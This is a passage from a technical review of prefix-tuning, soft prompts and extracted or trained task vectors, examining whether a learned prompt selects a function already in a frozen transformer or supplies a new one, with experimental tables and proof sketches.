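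Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors that made GPT-2 label the emotion in a text. In the first layer, the division of attention among the ten vectors hardly changed from one text to another, so they acted much like a single vector. In the third layer, however, the attention to three of them varied a lot. Petrov and colleagues suggest that training places competing demands on each vector, since the same numbers determine both how much attention it gets and what it adds to the output.

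### Choosing between trained skills

To find out what a prefix can do within these limits, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew which skills each one had learned. Their main model had one layer with four attention heads. Each training example was a sequence of ten random digits followed by one of four answers: the digits in ascending order, the digits in descending order, each digit plus one, or each digit plus two. The four answers were equally common, and nothing in the input indicated which one would follow.

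They then froze the model and trained a single-vector prefix for each task. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Context | Ascending | Descending | Add 1 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 25% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| Prefix for ascending | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix for descending | 0% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Prefix for adding 1 | 0% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Prefix for adding 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

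The model scored about 25% in the first row because nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, not because it was bad at the tasks. It did each of them about a quarter of the time. With a prefix, it did the chosen task almost every time and the others almost never.

This is a very clear case of selection. One vector, the same for every query, determined which sub-mapping the model applied. The function was certainly in the weights, because the model had been performing it without any prefix.

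Petrov and colleagues next tested whether a prefix could select a skill the model had not learned. They trained a model with one layer and one head only to sort in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning on descending order then reached 85%, so a model of this size can do the task, but a prefix of one vector reached 0%. The attention patterns matched what the algebra predicts. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and after full fine-tuning it attended to the largest first. With the prefix, it still attended to the zeros, but less strongly. The prefix also reduced accuracy on ascending order to 0%.

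### Combining skills, and failing to learn new ones

Many tasks people use prefixes for do not appear in pretraining in exactly that form, so a prefix must be able to do more than select a trained task. Petrov and colleagues trained a deeper model on the same four tasks and gave it a prefix of twelve vectors. (The paper gives this model's depth as 40 layers, but its comparison of methods describes a 4-layer model trained in the same way, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) They tried two tasks that the model had never seen. The first sorts the digits in ascending order and then adds one to each. The second, called double histogram, replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

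A learned prefix raised accuracy from 0% to 93% on sorting and adding, but only from 0% to 1% on counting. The model had learned to sort and to add in pretraining, and the prefix got it to do both at once. It had never had to find other copies of a digit and count them. A transformer with two layers of two heads each can do this perfectly, so the task is not inherently hard for transformers.

The prefix did not fail for lack of trainable parameters. Petrov and colleagues compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. On the 4-layer model, they used a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, which had exactly as many trainable parameters as a prefix of twelve vectors. It reached 92% on the counting task, where the prefix got 0%.

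They applied LoRA only to the MLPs, however, so the matrices that produce attention scores stayed the same. Any change in how the heads attended therefore came from the different inputs the MLPs gave them, and a prefix can also change the inputs to later layers. So the fixed proportions within one head cannot fully explain why the prefix failed to make the model count.

The gap between the prefix and LoRA was even larger in a test of memory. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to translate 4,921 English words into German, with 99.3% accuracy, then tried to teach it to translate into Spanish instead. With a prefix of 66 vectors, it got 0.18% right, or about ten words, such as "solar" and "orbital", which are the same in English and Spanish. With LoRA, which used slightly fewer trainable numbers, it reached 94.8% in half the training steps. Both scores are for the words used in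 training, so they measure only memorisation.

The prefix was large enough to store the vocabulary. At five bits a letter, 4,921 words of eight letters take about 200,000 bits, while the prefix held 67,584 numbers, or over a million bits at 16 bits each. But the frozen network had no mechanism for looking up Spanish words in a prefix, and training the prefix did not produce a workaround.

The models never learned double histogram, even when Petrov and colleagues used prefixes of up to 100 vectors and models of up to 32 layers. Results were better on a related task, in which the model had to replace a digit with zero if it occurred fewer than N times, where N was the first digit of the sequence. Models with 16 and 32 layers reached about 50% with the longest prefix, and Petrov and colleagues concluded that combining trained skills may not fully explain what a prefix can learn.

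Two simple rules may help explain that result. When N is 0 or 1, the right answer is the input. When N is 5 or more, the right answer is nearly always a row of zeros, because a digit rarely occurs five times among ten digits. If the digits were random, as in the main experiments, a model using only these two rules would be right more than half the time without counting.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) draws from this work the informal rule that a new task must be similar enough to the pretraining tasks that the weights already contain the circuits it needs. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. For example, before the experiments, it would not have been obvious that a network that can sort and add has nothing it could use for counting.

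### The prefix as a task selector

In the four-task model, the prefix can only shrink each head's output and add a constant vector to it, yet it switches the model from sorting to adding. Petrov and colleagues propose that the attention layer works on all four tasks at once and puts their solutions in different parts of the residual stream. On this account, the constant vector falls in a part of the stream that indicates which task is wanted, which biases the MLP towards turning that task's solution into the answer.

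The accuracies in the table show that the switch works. The attention patterns show that the heads had specialised: one attended first to large digits, one to small digits, and two went through the digits in order. The attention needed for every task was therefore present whichever task the model performed. The attention layer's output was also plotted for ten sequences at the last input position, where the model's choice of first digit determines the task. In the two dimensions plotted, which were picked at random, the outputs without a prefix did not indicate which task the model would perform, but with prefixes they formed a separate cluster for each task.

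The rest is inference, and they word it cautiously, with "likely" and "may". They did not isolate the four solutions in the residual stream, or any part of the stream that indicates the task. The clusters are also weaker evidence than they look, because each prefix adds its own constant vector to the output. Outputs with the same prefix would therefore tend to cluster even if the model selected tasks in a different way.

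One such way follows from the formula. A prefix vector has a different score in each head, so it could take nearly all the attention in the heads that a task doesn't need but little in the others. Sorting in ascending order would then work because the head that normally attends to large digits would attend almost entirely to the prefix, leaving the MLP with less to select between. If the model instead computes every solution in parallel, a simple decoder should be able to read the descending answer from the residual stream while the ascending prefix is in place. Most of that information should be missing if the prefix has diverted the attention of the heads that supply it.

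Neither account describes parts as separate as the strongest claim requires. The specialised heads suggest some division of labour, but two of the four heads go through the digits in order, which is necessary for both addition tasks. Settling the question would require damaging the heads one at a time under each prefix.

### A single vector that contains the whole function

A prefix can also supply a function if the network is built for it. Petrov and colleagues prove that for any vocabulary of V tokens, there is a transformer in which one trained vector can specify any of the V^V functions from a single input token to a single output token. An ordinary token in the same place could specify at most V of them. For a vocabulary of ten tokens, that is at most ten of the ten billion possible functions.

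The construction is a lookup table. The added vector has one entry for each possible input, and the entry for input i is the desired output divided by V. With four tokens and the function 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2, the vector is (0.75, 0.25, 1, 0.5). Suppose the user's token is 2:

1. One attention head copies the added vector. A second head reads the user's token as (0, 1, 0, 0). Their sum is (0.75, 1.25, 1, 0.5).
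2. The MLP subtracts 1 from every entry and replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (0, 0.25, 0, 0).
3. It adds up the entries to get 0.25, which the last layer decodes as token 1, the correct output.

This is consistent with the limits on attention, because neither head has to attend to anything new when the function changes. The vector contains all the information about the function, and the weights only provide a way to read it. The vector specifies the function just as a and b specify the line y = ax + b, but with more coefficients. In a later paper, Petrov and colleagues extended the idea to much more general functions.

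So we can't tell from the form of a context whether it selects a stored function or supplies a new one. A single vector in front of the query selected a stored skill in the four-task model but supplies an entire function here, because the models' weights differ. Petrov and colleagues argue that real models do not behave like the lookup machine, since they learn from ordinary tokens, which don't require them to decode a table packed into a single vector. The Spanish experiment supports their argument, at least for a small model.

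### What changes in later layers

The proportions stay fixed only within one layer. A prefix at the first layer changes that layer's output, which is the input to the second. Petrov and colleagues work through the simplest case, two attention layers with nothing between them. With the prefix, the second layer's score between positions i and j is the sum of a constant, a term that depends only on the token at i, a term that depends only on the token at j, and a scaled-down version of the original score.

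The term for j can change which content tokens receive the most attention. If it is larger by 1 for one token than for another, the first token's attention relative to the second grows by a factor of about 2.7. A prefix can therefore make the second layer attend more to a certain kind of token, such as large digits. In this simple case, a prefix cannot create a new interaction between two tokens, though fine-tuning can. Counting needs such an interaction, because each token must attend to copies of itself. A real transformer also has MLPs between its attention layers, which make the possible effects much harder to characterise.

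Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the single-layer result again in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, and show that attention over the content keeps its original proportions only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. At higher layers, the proportions match what the layer would compute without its own prefix, but from input that earlier prefixes have already changed. They conclude that the result does not show that anything is impossible for the network as a whole. Petrov and colleagues also say that their experiments mostly use toy problems and that it remains to be seen how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

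### Prefixes in large models

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes of 32 vectors for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took the attention weights from the final layer, removed the prefix positions and rescaled the rest. The prefix had considerably changed the pattern of attention over the content. This is consistent with the algebra, because the prefix had already altered the outputs of many earlier layers. But it rules out the simple explanation that prefixes perform poorly in large models because they can't change what the model attends to. The attention maps come from only two example texts, so they show that such changes happen but are little evidence of how common they are.

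The prefixes did perform poorly. Wang and colleagues trained each method on one example per label, for three classification tasks.

| Model and task | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 28 emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 14 topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 7.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 6 date answers | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 16.7% |
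| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 28 emotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 14 topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 6 date answers | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 16.7% |

Given these numbers, a failed prefix is poor evidence that a function is missing. Petrov and colleagues suggest using their theory to infer that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill that the task needs. But 28 examples cannot teach a model what 28 emotions are, so LoRA must have drawn mostly on what LLaMA2 already knew. The prefix was trained on the same examples and used almost none of that knowledge.

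Wang and colleagues blame a trade-off that follows from the same formula, because the prefix and the content share a fixed total of attention. If every prefix vector and token had the same score, a prefix of 32 vectors would take half the attention from a text of 32 tokens and obscure much of the input. With 3,200 tokens, it would take 1% and have little effect. As evidence, they found that longer prefixes moved the model's internal representations further from the original. Similarity to the original, where 1 means no change, was 0.88 with 16 vectors and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA.

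Their remedy is to stop the prefix from competing with the input for attention. The head computes its normal output, and a separate trained matrix adds a vector that depends on the current token. With LLaMA2, this method scored 45.2% on emotions and 71.2% on dates, better than LoRA or full fine-tuning. However, it also lets the added vector vary much more freely. An ordinary prefix changed the last layer's attention output mainly in a few directions, much as Petrov and colleagues had found in GPT-2, while the new method's changes were spread over many. The better scores could come from removing the competition or from this extra freedom, so they do not show that the trade-off was the main problem.

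Other large models have done well with ordinary prefixes. Gupta and colleagues trained prefixes on worked solutions to reasoning problems, trying lengths from 1 to 1,024 vectors and keeping the best. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a prefix scored 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On competition mathematics, no method noticeably improved on the original model's score of about 13%. Soft prompts gave only modest gains.

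Some of the disagreement may be due to how the prefixes were trained. Wang and colleagues used a single prefix length and very few examples, and Li and Liang had already found that a prefix trained directly is very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Poor scores in one set-up therefore don't establish a limit on what prefixes can do in large models. The high score on science questions also doesn't show that a prefix can teach a large model to reason, because the prefix may have brought out a way of reasoning that Qwen already had. Petrov and colleagues could say which skills their models had because they chose the training data, but nobody has a comparable list for Qwen.

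## Whether a learned prompt selects an existing function or supplies a new one

Choosing one of 16 stored functions takes 4 bits. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, with 4,096 numbers in each and 16 bits per number, holds 20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits, enough for about 160,000 characters of plain text. A trained prompt could therefore contain a full description of the function that the frozen model performs. A written prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds only about 312 bits.

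A model may be unable to use most of the information a soft prompt can hold. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can reliably make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. They also prove that every transformer has a limit on how much it can memorise this way, however long the prompt. But neither result shows that the amount a model can use is small, so a prompt might still supply the whole function.

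### Context as evidence about the source of a text

One influential theory treats a prompt as evidence. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as biographies, recipes and arguments between strangers, and a model predicts better if it can work out which kind it is reading. An ideal predictor makes a separate prediction for each source s, then averages them, weighting each source by its probability given the context so far:

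p(next token | context) = Σ_s p(next token | s, context) × p(s | context)

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, introduced this account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. They wrote it as an integral over "concepts"; *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the plain sum. (The same formula lies behind the idea that a model infers which character is speaking.)

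Suppose each text is a series of flips of a single coin. In half the texts the coin lands heads 20% of the time, and in the other half it lands heads 80% of the time. Before any flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probabilities of the two coins are 0.2 and 0.8, so the prediction becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After three heads in a row, the second coin has a probability of 98.5% and the prediction is 0.79. The context has almost selected one coin, but the rule for making predictions hasn't changed.

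Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then ends with Marie Curie's name. Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so the examples are evidence for that concept, even though no biography jumps from person to person like this. Xie and colleagues prove that, if the right concept is different enough from the others, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. They also trained small transformers on artificial text with this structure. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and removing the concepts from the training text showed that this ability depended on them.

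The proof assumes that the right concept was among those in pretraining, so it describes how selection would work but cannot establish whether a particular prompt selects anything. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model might commit to the most likely source instead of averaging.

### What a prompt can do to a network trained on coin flips

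Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), using a problem simple enough that they could calculate the ideal predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Each training sequence was 100 flips of one coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

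After n flips with h heads, the ideal predicted probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This fraction is the exact average over infinitely many possible coins, and computing it takes only two counts. When Genewein and colleagues plotted the two main directions in which the trained networks' internal states varied, one tracked the number of flips and the other the ratio of heads to tails. So a network can behave like a mixture of infinitely many sources without storing a separate function for any of them.

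They then asked whether a prefix of six positions could adapt the frozen networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After six flips with h heads, the prediction is (h + 1)/8. This is 0.125 for no heads, 0.25 for one and higher for more, so no six-flip prompt gives exactly 0.2.

The prompt must also keep later predictions at 0.2. After three tails the prediction is exactly 1/5, but if the next flip is a head, it jumps to 2/6. Someone who knew the coin's bias would stay at 0.2 whatever the flips showed. A prompt of ordinary flips can come close to this only if it is very long. After 998 flips with 199 heads, the prediction is 0.2, and another head moves it only to 0.2008.

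Genewein and colleagues tested all 64 sequences of six flips as prefixes. They also trained three other kinds of prefix: blends of heads and tails, arbitrary pairs of numbers in place of the two tokens, and soft prompts with 128 numbers at each position. They scored each prefix by how much worse the network's predictions were than those of someone who knew the coin's bias. Only the soft prompts reached optimal performance, and they did so in both networks. The soft prompts were trained on sequences of 50 flips but still did well at 200.

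The 20% coin was among the coins in pretraining, so by the Bayesian account the soft prompt selected it. The prompt's size can't confirm this, because its 768 numbers could hold far more than the few bits needed to write down "always predict 0.2". We can say the coin was already covered only because Genewein and colleagues designed the training data. Even so, the prompt may only have set the counts in one general rule, much as choosing a slope and intercept sets a straight line.

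The next target was a mixture of two coins, the 20% and 80% coins from the example above. The ideal predictor for this target differs from the one the networks had learned. After 11 heads and 10 tails, it gives a 68% chance of another head, because the coin must be one of the two and the extra head makes the 80% coin more likely. A predictor that allows for any bias gives 12/23, or 52%.

No prefix reached optimal performance on the two-coin target. Soft prompts helped, but lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 made little difference. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

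The theory predicts this failure for prefixes made of ordinary flips. To succeed, the prefix would have to put all the probability on two kinds of coin, those that land heads with probability 0.2 and those that do so with probability 0.8. But if all coins start out equally likely, any run of flips produces a distribution with a single peak, at the share of heads seen so far, and more flips only narrow that peak. The proof doesn't cover soft prompts, which can put a network into states that no series of flips would produce, so their failure here is an experimental finding.

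The limit also depends on the pretraining data. If pretraining had included only coins with a probability of heads below one third or above two thirds, an equal number of heads and tails would have left two peaks in the posterior. A prompt can therefore fail even when the target is made of familiar parts. Both coins were familiar here, but pretraining had never limited the possibilities to those two.

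### Soft prompts also work on networks that have learned nothing

Genewein and colleagues then trained soft prompts for a transformer whose weights were still random. With six trained vectors placed before the input, the transformer came close to optimal performance on the two-coin mixture and on the full range of coins, where it had to adjust its predictions as it saw more flips. Performance stayed close to optimal for 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt, and then degraded rapidly.

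This network had processed no coin flips before the prompt training began, so any information about coins came from the 256,000 sequences used in that training. The random weights must also have contributed something, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that fairly complex algorithms are easily available in an untrained transformer. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly already computes an average over earlier tokens, which is most of the computation needed to track the share of heads. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM, so the transformer's architecture probably matters.

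When a trained soft prompt makes a pretrained model perform a task well, the model may have learned the task in pretraining, or the prompt's own training may have supplied the function. If a prompt of the same size can produce the same performance in a network with random weights, the result didn't require pretraining. Good performance alone then doesn't show that the prompt brought out an existing function, because the network could have provided only general-purpose computation.

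The sharp decline after 50 flips may reflect a harder target rather than a supplied function. The single-coin prompt for the pretrained network kept working up to 200 flips, but predicting a single known coin requires a constant answer, which is easier to sustain than one that must keep adapting.

Researchers had met the same problem when they used prompts to measure how many facts a language model has stored. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained continuous prompts that got a model to predict an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard test. They then ran control experiments to test whether the prompts were recovering facts from the model or had learned from their own training data. According to *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, optimised prompts can "retrieve" facts even from randomly initialised models. A prompt can do this by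 learning which answers are common. If half the people in a test set speak French, a prompt that always produces "French" will score 50%.

### How a prompt can carry a function into a random network

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, provide an exact recipe for supplying a function. Their network has a single attention head with random weights. The query is a point x, the target is a function f(x), and each prompt vector stores one example of the function: a location x_i and the value y_i at that location. The prompted network then approximates

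f(x) ≈ Σ_i w_i y_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

This is a weighted average of the stored values, with nearby examples counting most. The number h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Suppose the prompt stores the values 5, 7 and 4 at locations 0, 1 and 2, and h is 0.5. For a query at 1.1, the weights are 0.09, 0.98 and 0.20, and the output is 6.4.

Attention suits this calculation because it already computes a weighted average with exponential weights. To build the prompt, Hsu and Lai work out what each vector must be for the random matrices to produce the required scores and values:

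1. The part of the attention score that depends on the query must equal x·x_i/h².
2. The constant part must equal −‖x_i‖²/2h² + β, where β is a number large enough to draw attention away from the query itself.
3. The vector's contribution to the output must equal y_i.

These equations are linear, and if the vectors are long enough, random weights allow a solution with probability 1. As the number of stored examples grows, the error shrinks towards zero for any reasonably smooth function. In tests with a function on a sphere, the prompted random network matched the formula almost exactly.

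Here the prompt clearly supplies the function, because the weights are random numbers drawn without reference to any function, and a different function needs different prompt vectors. This also fits the limits on attention described earlier, since the query is the only content token and there is no attention to redivide among content tokens.

Hsu and Lai also tried to find prompts by training instead of solving the equations. This worked well when only the attention weights were random. When the embedding and output layers were random too, training failed to find a useful prompt, even though solving the equations still produced a good one. They attribute the failure to attention scores too large for training to handle.

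### What the theorems on prompting prove

Several papers prove that prompting is "universal", but most of these theorems concern a transformer built specifically for the proof. Such theorems don't show that any pretrained model already contains every function and needs only the right prompt.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves, as its main theorem, that for any chosen error and any limit on how fast the functions may change, a single transformer can approximate every function within that limit, given a suitable prompt for each. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It then assigns each function a prompt as its index and constructs a transformer that reads the index and computes the corresponding function.

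An index to a stored function can be as long as a full description of that function. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions, so an index takes 8 bits. Writing out a function in full also takes 8 bits, because each of the four inputs needs a 2-bit output. A network that takes an 8-bit prompt and computes the corresponding function could therefore be selecting a stored function or reading the function from the prompt, like the lookup-table transformer of the previous section.

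Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, reduced the required network size by proving that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. They also bound the length of the prefix. Meyer and colleagues count this among the results that use specially designed weights, despite the word "pretrained" in the title. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that Petrov and colleagues' guarantees do not imply that training could find the prefix in practice.

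Some constructions need enormous prompts. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one, published by Hu and colleagues in 2025, needs more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two input-output pairs. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. An ordinary computer can do the same with the right program, and it doesn't already contain every program, so the proof doesn't show that the transformer already contains every function.

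Hsu and Lai's theorem is unusual because it applies to almost every random network of a given design, though that design lacks the MLPs, multiple layers and residual stream of a real transformer. It is also the result in which the prompt most clearly supplies the function. A proof that prompting is universal, even for a wide class of networks, is therefore not evidence that prompts select functions the networks already have.

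Theorems about the limits of prompting bear more directly on what a prompt can do to a particular model. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, there are simple datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer memorise. For deeper transformers, they give conditions under which a prompt can teach only functions that map different inputs to different outputs. These conditions are sufficient for the limit to apply, but one would have to check whether a real model meets them.

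In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary tokens. They prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later part of the answer. They also prove that when the prompt is much longer than the query and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. Both results hold for any fixed transformer of the kind they study, but only when the difference in length exceeds a threshold that depends on the model.

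They also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A researcher who fails to find a written prompt may just have searched badly, as with Hsu and Lai's trained prompts.

For telling selection from supply, their most useful result concerns how many examples a prompt must work on before we can expect it to work on others. Let N be the number of examples, L the maximum prompt length and T the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on the examples differs from the success rate on all such queries by at most

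(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

For prompts of up to 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a gap of no more than 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 183,000 examples. The guarantee covers every possible prompt and every transformer, so most real cases would need far fewer. But Yu and colleagues construct a transformer for which a prompt with somewhat more tokens than there are examples works on those examples and fails on nearly everything else. Soft prompts hold much more information per position, so the formula doesn't apply to them and the risk of memorisation is presumably greater.

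### Whether people can read a trained prompt

If a soft prompt meant something like "sort these digits", that would suggest that it selects an existing function, because such a short instruction can't contain a sorting method. Attempts to read soft prompts have mostly failed. Genewein and colleagues report that Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found soft prompts generally hard to interpret, including by mapping them to ordinary tokens. *Give Me the Facts!* describes the optimised prompts used to retrieve facts as largely uninterpretable.

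The coin experiment suggests why translating a soft prompt into tokens can fail even when it is done perfectly. The only tokens are heads and tails, so replacing each of the six trained vectors with its nearest token gives one of the 64 possible six-flip sequences. Genewein and colleagues tested all 64, and none worked as well as the soft prompt, so the translation must lose whatever made the soft prompt better. Plotting the network's internal state was more informative because it showed how the state produced by the soft prompt compared with those produced by real flips.

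Prompts restricted to ordinary tokens can also be unreadable. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), who found that the best token sequence can change greatly with the pretraining data, the target and even the length of the sequences. An unreadable prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt supplies a new function, because it may be selecting an existing one in a way that can't be expressed in words.

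### Controls that separate selecting from supplying

A study should also train a prompt of the same size, on the same data, for an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If this network does nearly as well as the pretrained one, the result is little evidence that the prompt relies on what the model learned in pretraining. If it does badly, the cause may be the scale of the random weights, as in Hsu and Lai's failed training runs. One remedy is to shuffle the pretrained weights within each matrix, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights in the same range.

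**Scrambled targets.** Another control keeps the queries but assigns their answers at random. If a prompt can still be trained to produce those answers, it has enough capacity to store that many pairs, so its accuracy on the real training examples is not evidence of selection. A less drastic version swaps labels consistently, such as always using "joy" to mean anger. The model may already be able to recognise the emotions, but the prompt has to supply the new labels. Specifying a complete reassignment of 28 emotions takes about 98 bits, so a prompt that learns it carries at least that much new information.

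The argument from size becomes stronger as the prompt shrinks. Using fewer vectors helps, but even one vector can hold too much information for the argument to work. Researchers can reduce the information further by rounding the numbers coarsely or allowing only a few of them to vary, as Morris and colleagues did with their 13-number update. The strongest evidence for selection would be a short written prompt that works as well as the trained one. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold only 78 bits, too few to describe most useful skills.

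**Held-out queries.** Testing on new queries rules out pure memorisation, but a supplied function can pass this test too. Hsu and Lai's random network gives good answers at locations between its stored examples, although all its information about the function comes from the prompt. The new queries should therefore differ from the training queries in ways that averaging over similar examples can't handle. For example, a prompt trained on sums of two-digit numbers could be tested on sums of six-digit numbers. If the pretrained model succeeds with a short prompt, and the same network with shuffled weights fails, the pretrained model most likely already had an addition function.

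## Vectors that make a model carry out a task

A prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, fast →" makes a large language model answer "slow". In 2023, two groups found that they could copy a vector from a run on such a prompt into a run without examples and often still get opposites. The model computes this vector as it processes the examples, so the vector needs no training of its own. This avoids the main difficulty with soft prompts, which is that training them can put the function into the prompt.

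### Extracting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model reduces the examples to a description of the task in its early layers, then applies that description to the query in its later layers. To test this on opposites, one would proceed as follows:

1. Write a prompt of example pairs that ends with a dummy query, which is a different word from the one to be tested: "hot → cold, up → down, big →".
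2. Run the model and copy the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This copy is the task vector.
3. Start a new run that contains only "fast →".
4. At layer L, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps the answer for "fast" out of the vector. The new run has no examples, so its later layers can get the task only from the vector. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on separate words, and a middle layer worked best.

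The experiments covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

They also put a vector for one task into a run with examples of another. In one test, the examples gave the last item of a list as the answer, and the vector came from prompts that gave the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time, and it also mostly followed the vector's task in the other two pairs of tasks they tried. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so those layers apparently relied mostly on the vector.

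### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. For opposites in GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the method is:

1. Run the model on many prompts with example opposites, and record each head's average output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot → down, up → cold"), so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
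3. During a shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Average each head's effect over all the tasks in the study, and keep the ten heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up those ten heads' average outputs for opposites. The sum is the function vector.
6. Run the model on a new word without examples, and add the function vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

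A task vector replaces the stream, while a function vector adds to it and leaves the model's information about the new word in place.

With the vector, GPT-J gave the right opposite for 48.2% of words. Its average over six tasks was 57.5% with a vector and 5.5% without one. Llama 2 70B averaged 83.8% with a vector. Todd and colleagues counted only words that the model had got right with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's ability the vector restores. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats a task vector as successfully formed only if accuracy with it is close to accuracy with examples. By that standard, GPT-J's vector for opposites is a partial success.

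The layers after the insertion must do something different with each word, because adding the same vector v can't by itself turn every word into its opposite. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then v + v would be zero, and so would v. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers.

They also converted the vector into words with the model's final matrix. The top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not a list of answers. When they built a new vector that matched only the top 100 words, it made the model give opposites just 4.8% of the time.

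### Training the vector instead

An extracted vector may work poorly because the extraction was poor. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) started with an arbitrary vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the frozen model give the right answers. They compared the methods on seven datasets, including opposites, capitals and the sentiment of film reviews. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for task vectors and 37.3% for function vectors. Eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%. Extracted vectors are sensitive to the choice of layer, so a single fixed layer is a hard test for them, but the trained vectors did better at every layer.

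Trained vectors also worked in more places. At the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, they reached 78.4%, while extracted vectors reached less than 3%. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that no single vector could make the model carry out the task.

The higher accuracy of trained vectors is harder to interpret because, like soft prompts, they are fitted to labelled answers and could contain part of the function.

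Such a vector may also do something simpler than select a function. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another to a second dataset of the same kind. Both datasets use the answers "true" and "false". The vector scored 46.2% on the second dataset and at most 1.3% on the other five. Yang and colleagues describe the 46.2% as nontrivial, but guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The vector apparently carried over which words to answer with, but there is no sign that it carried over the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

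Their analysis of film reviews suggests something similar. They fitted a matrix that predicts how a vector added at one layer changes the final layer. From this matrix and the two answer words, "positive" and "negative", they built a substitute vector designed to make both words more likely. At most layers it worked about as well as the trained vector. The model may already have computed whether a review was favourable, and needed the vector only to answer with the right words. This explanation can't account for the opposites task, where almost every query needs a different answer.

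### Mappings that a single vector conveys badly

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They analyse a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Given examples with inputs x_i and outputs y_i, it estimates a matrix and applies it to the query x:

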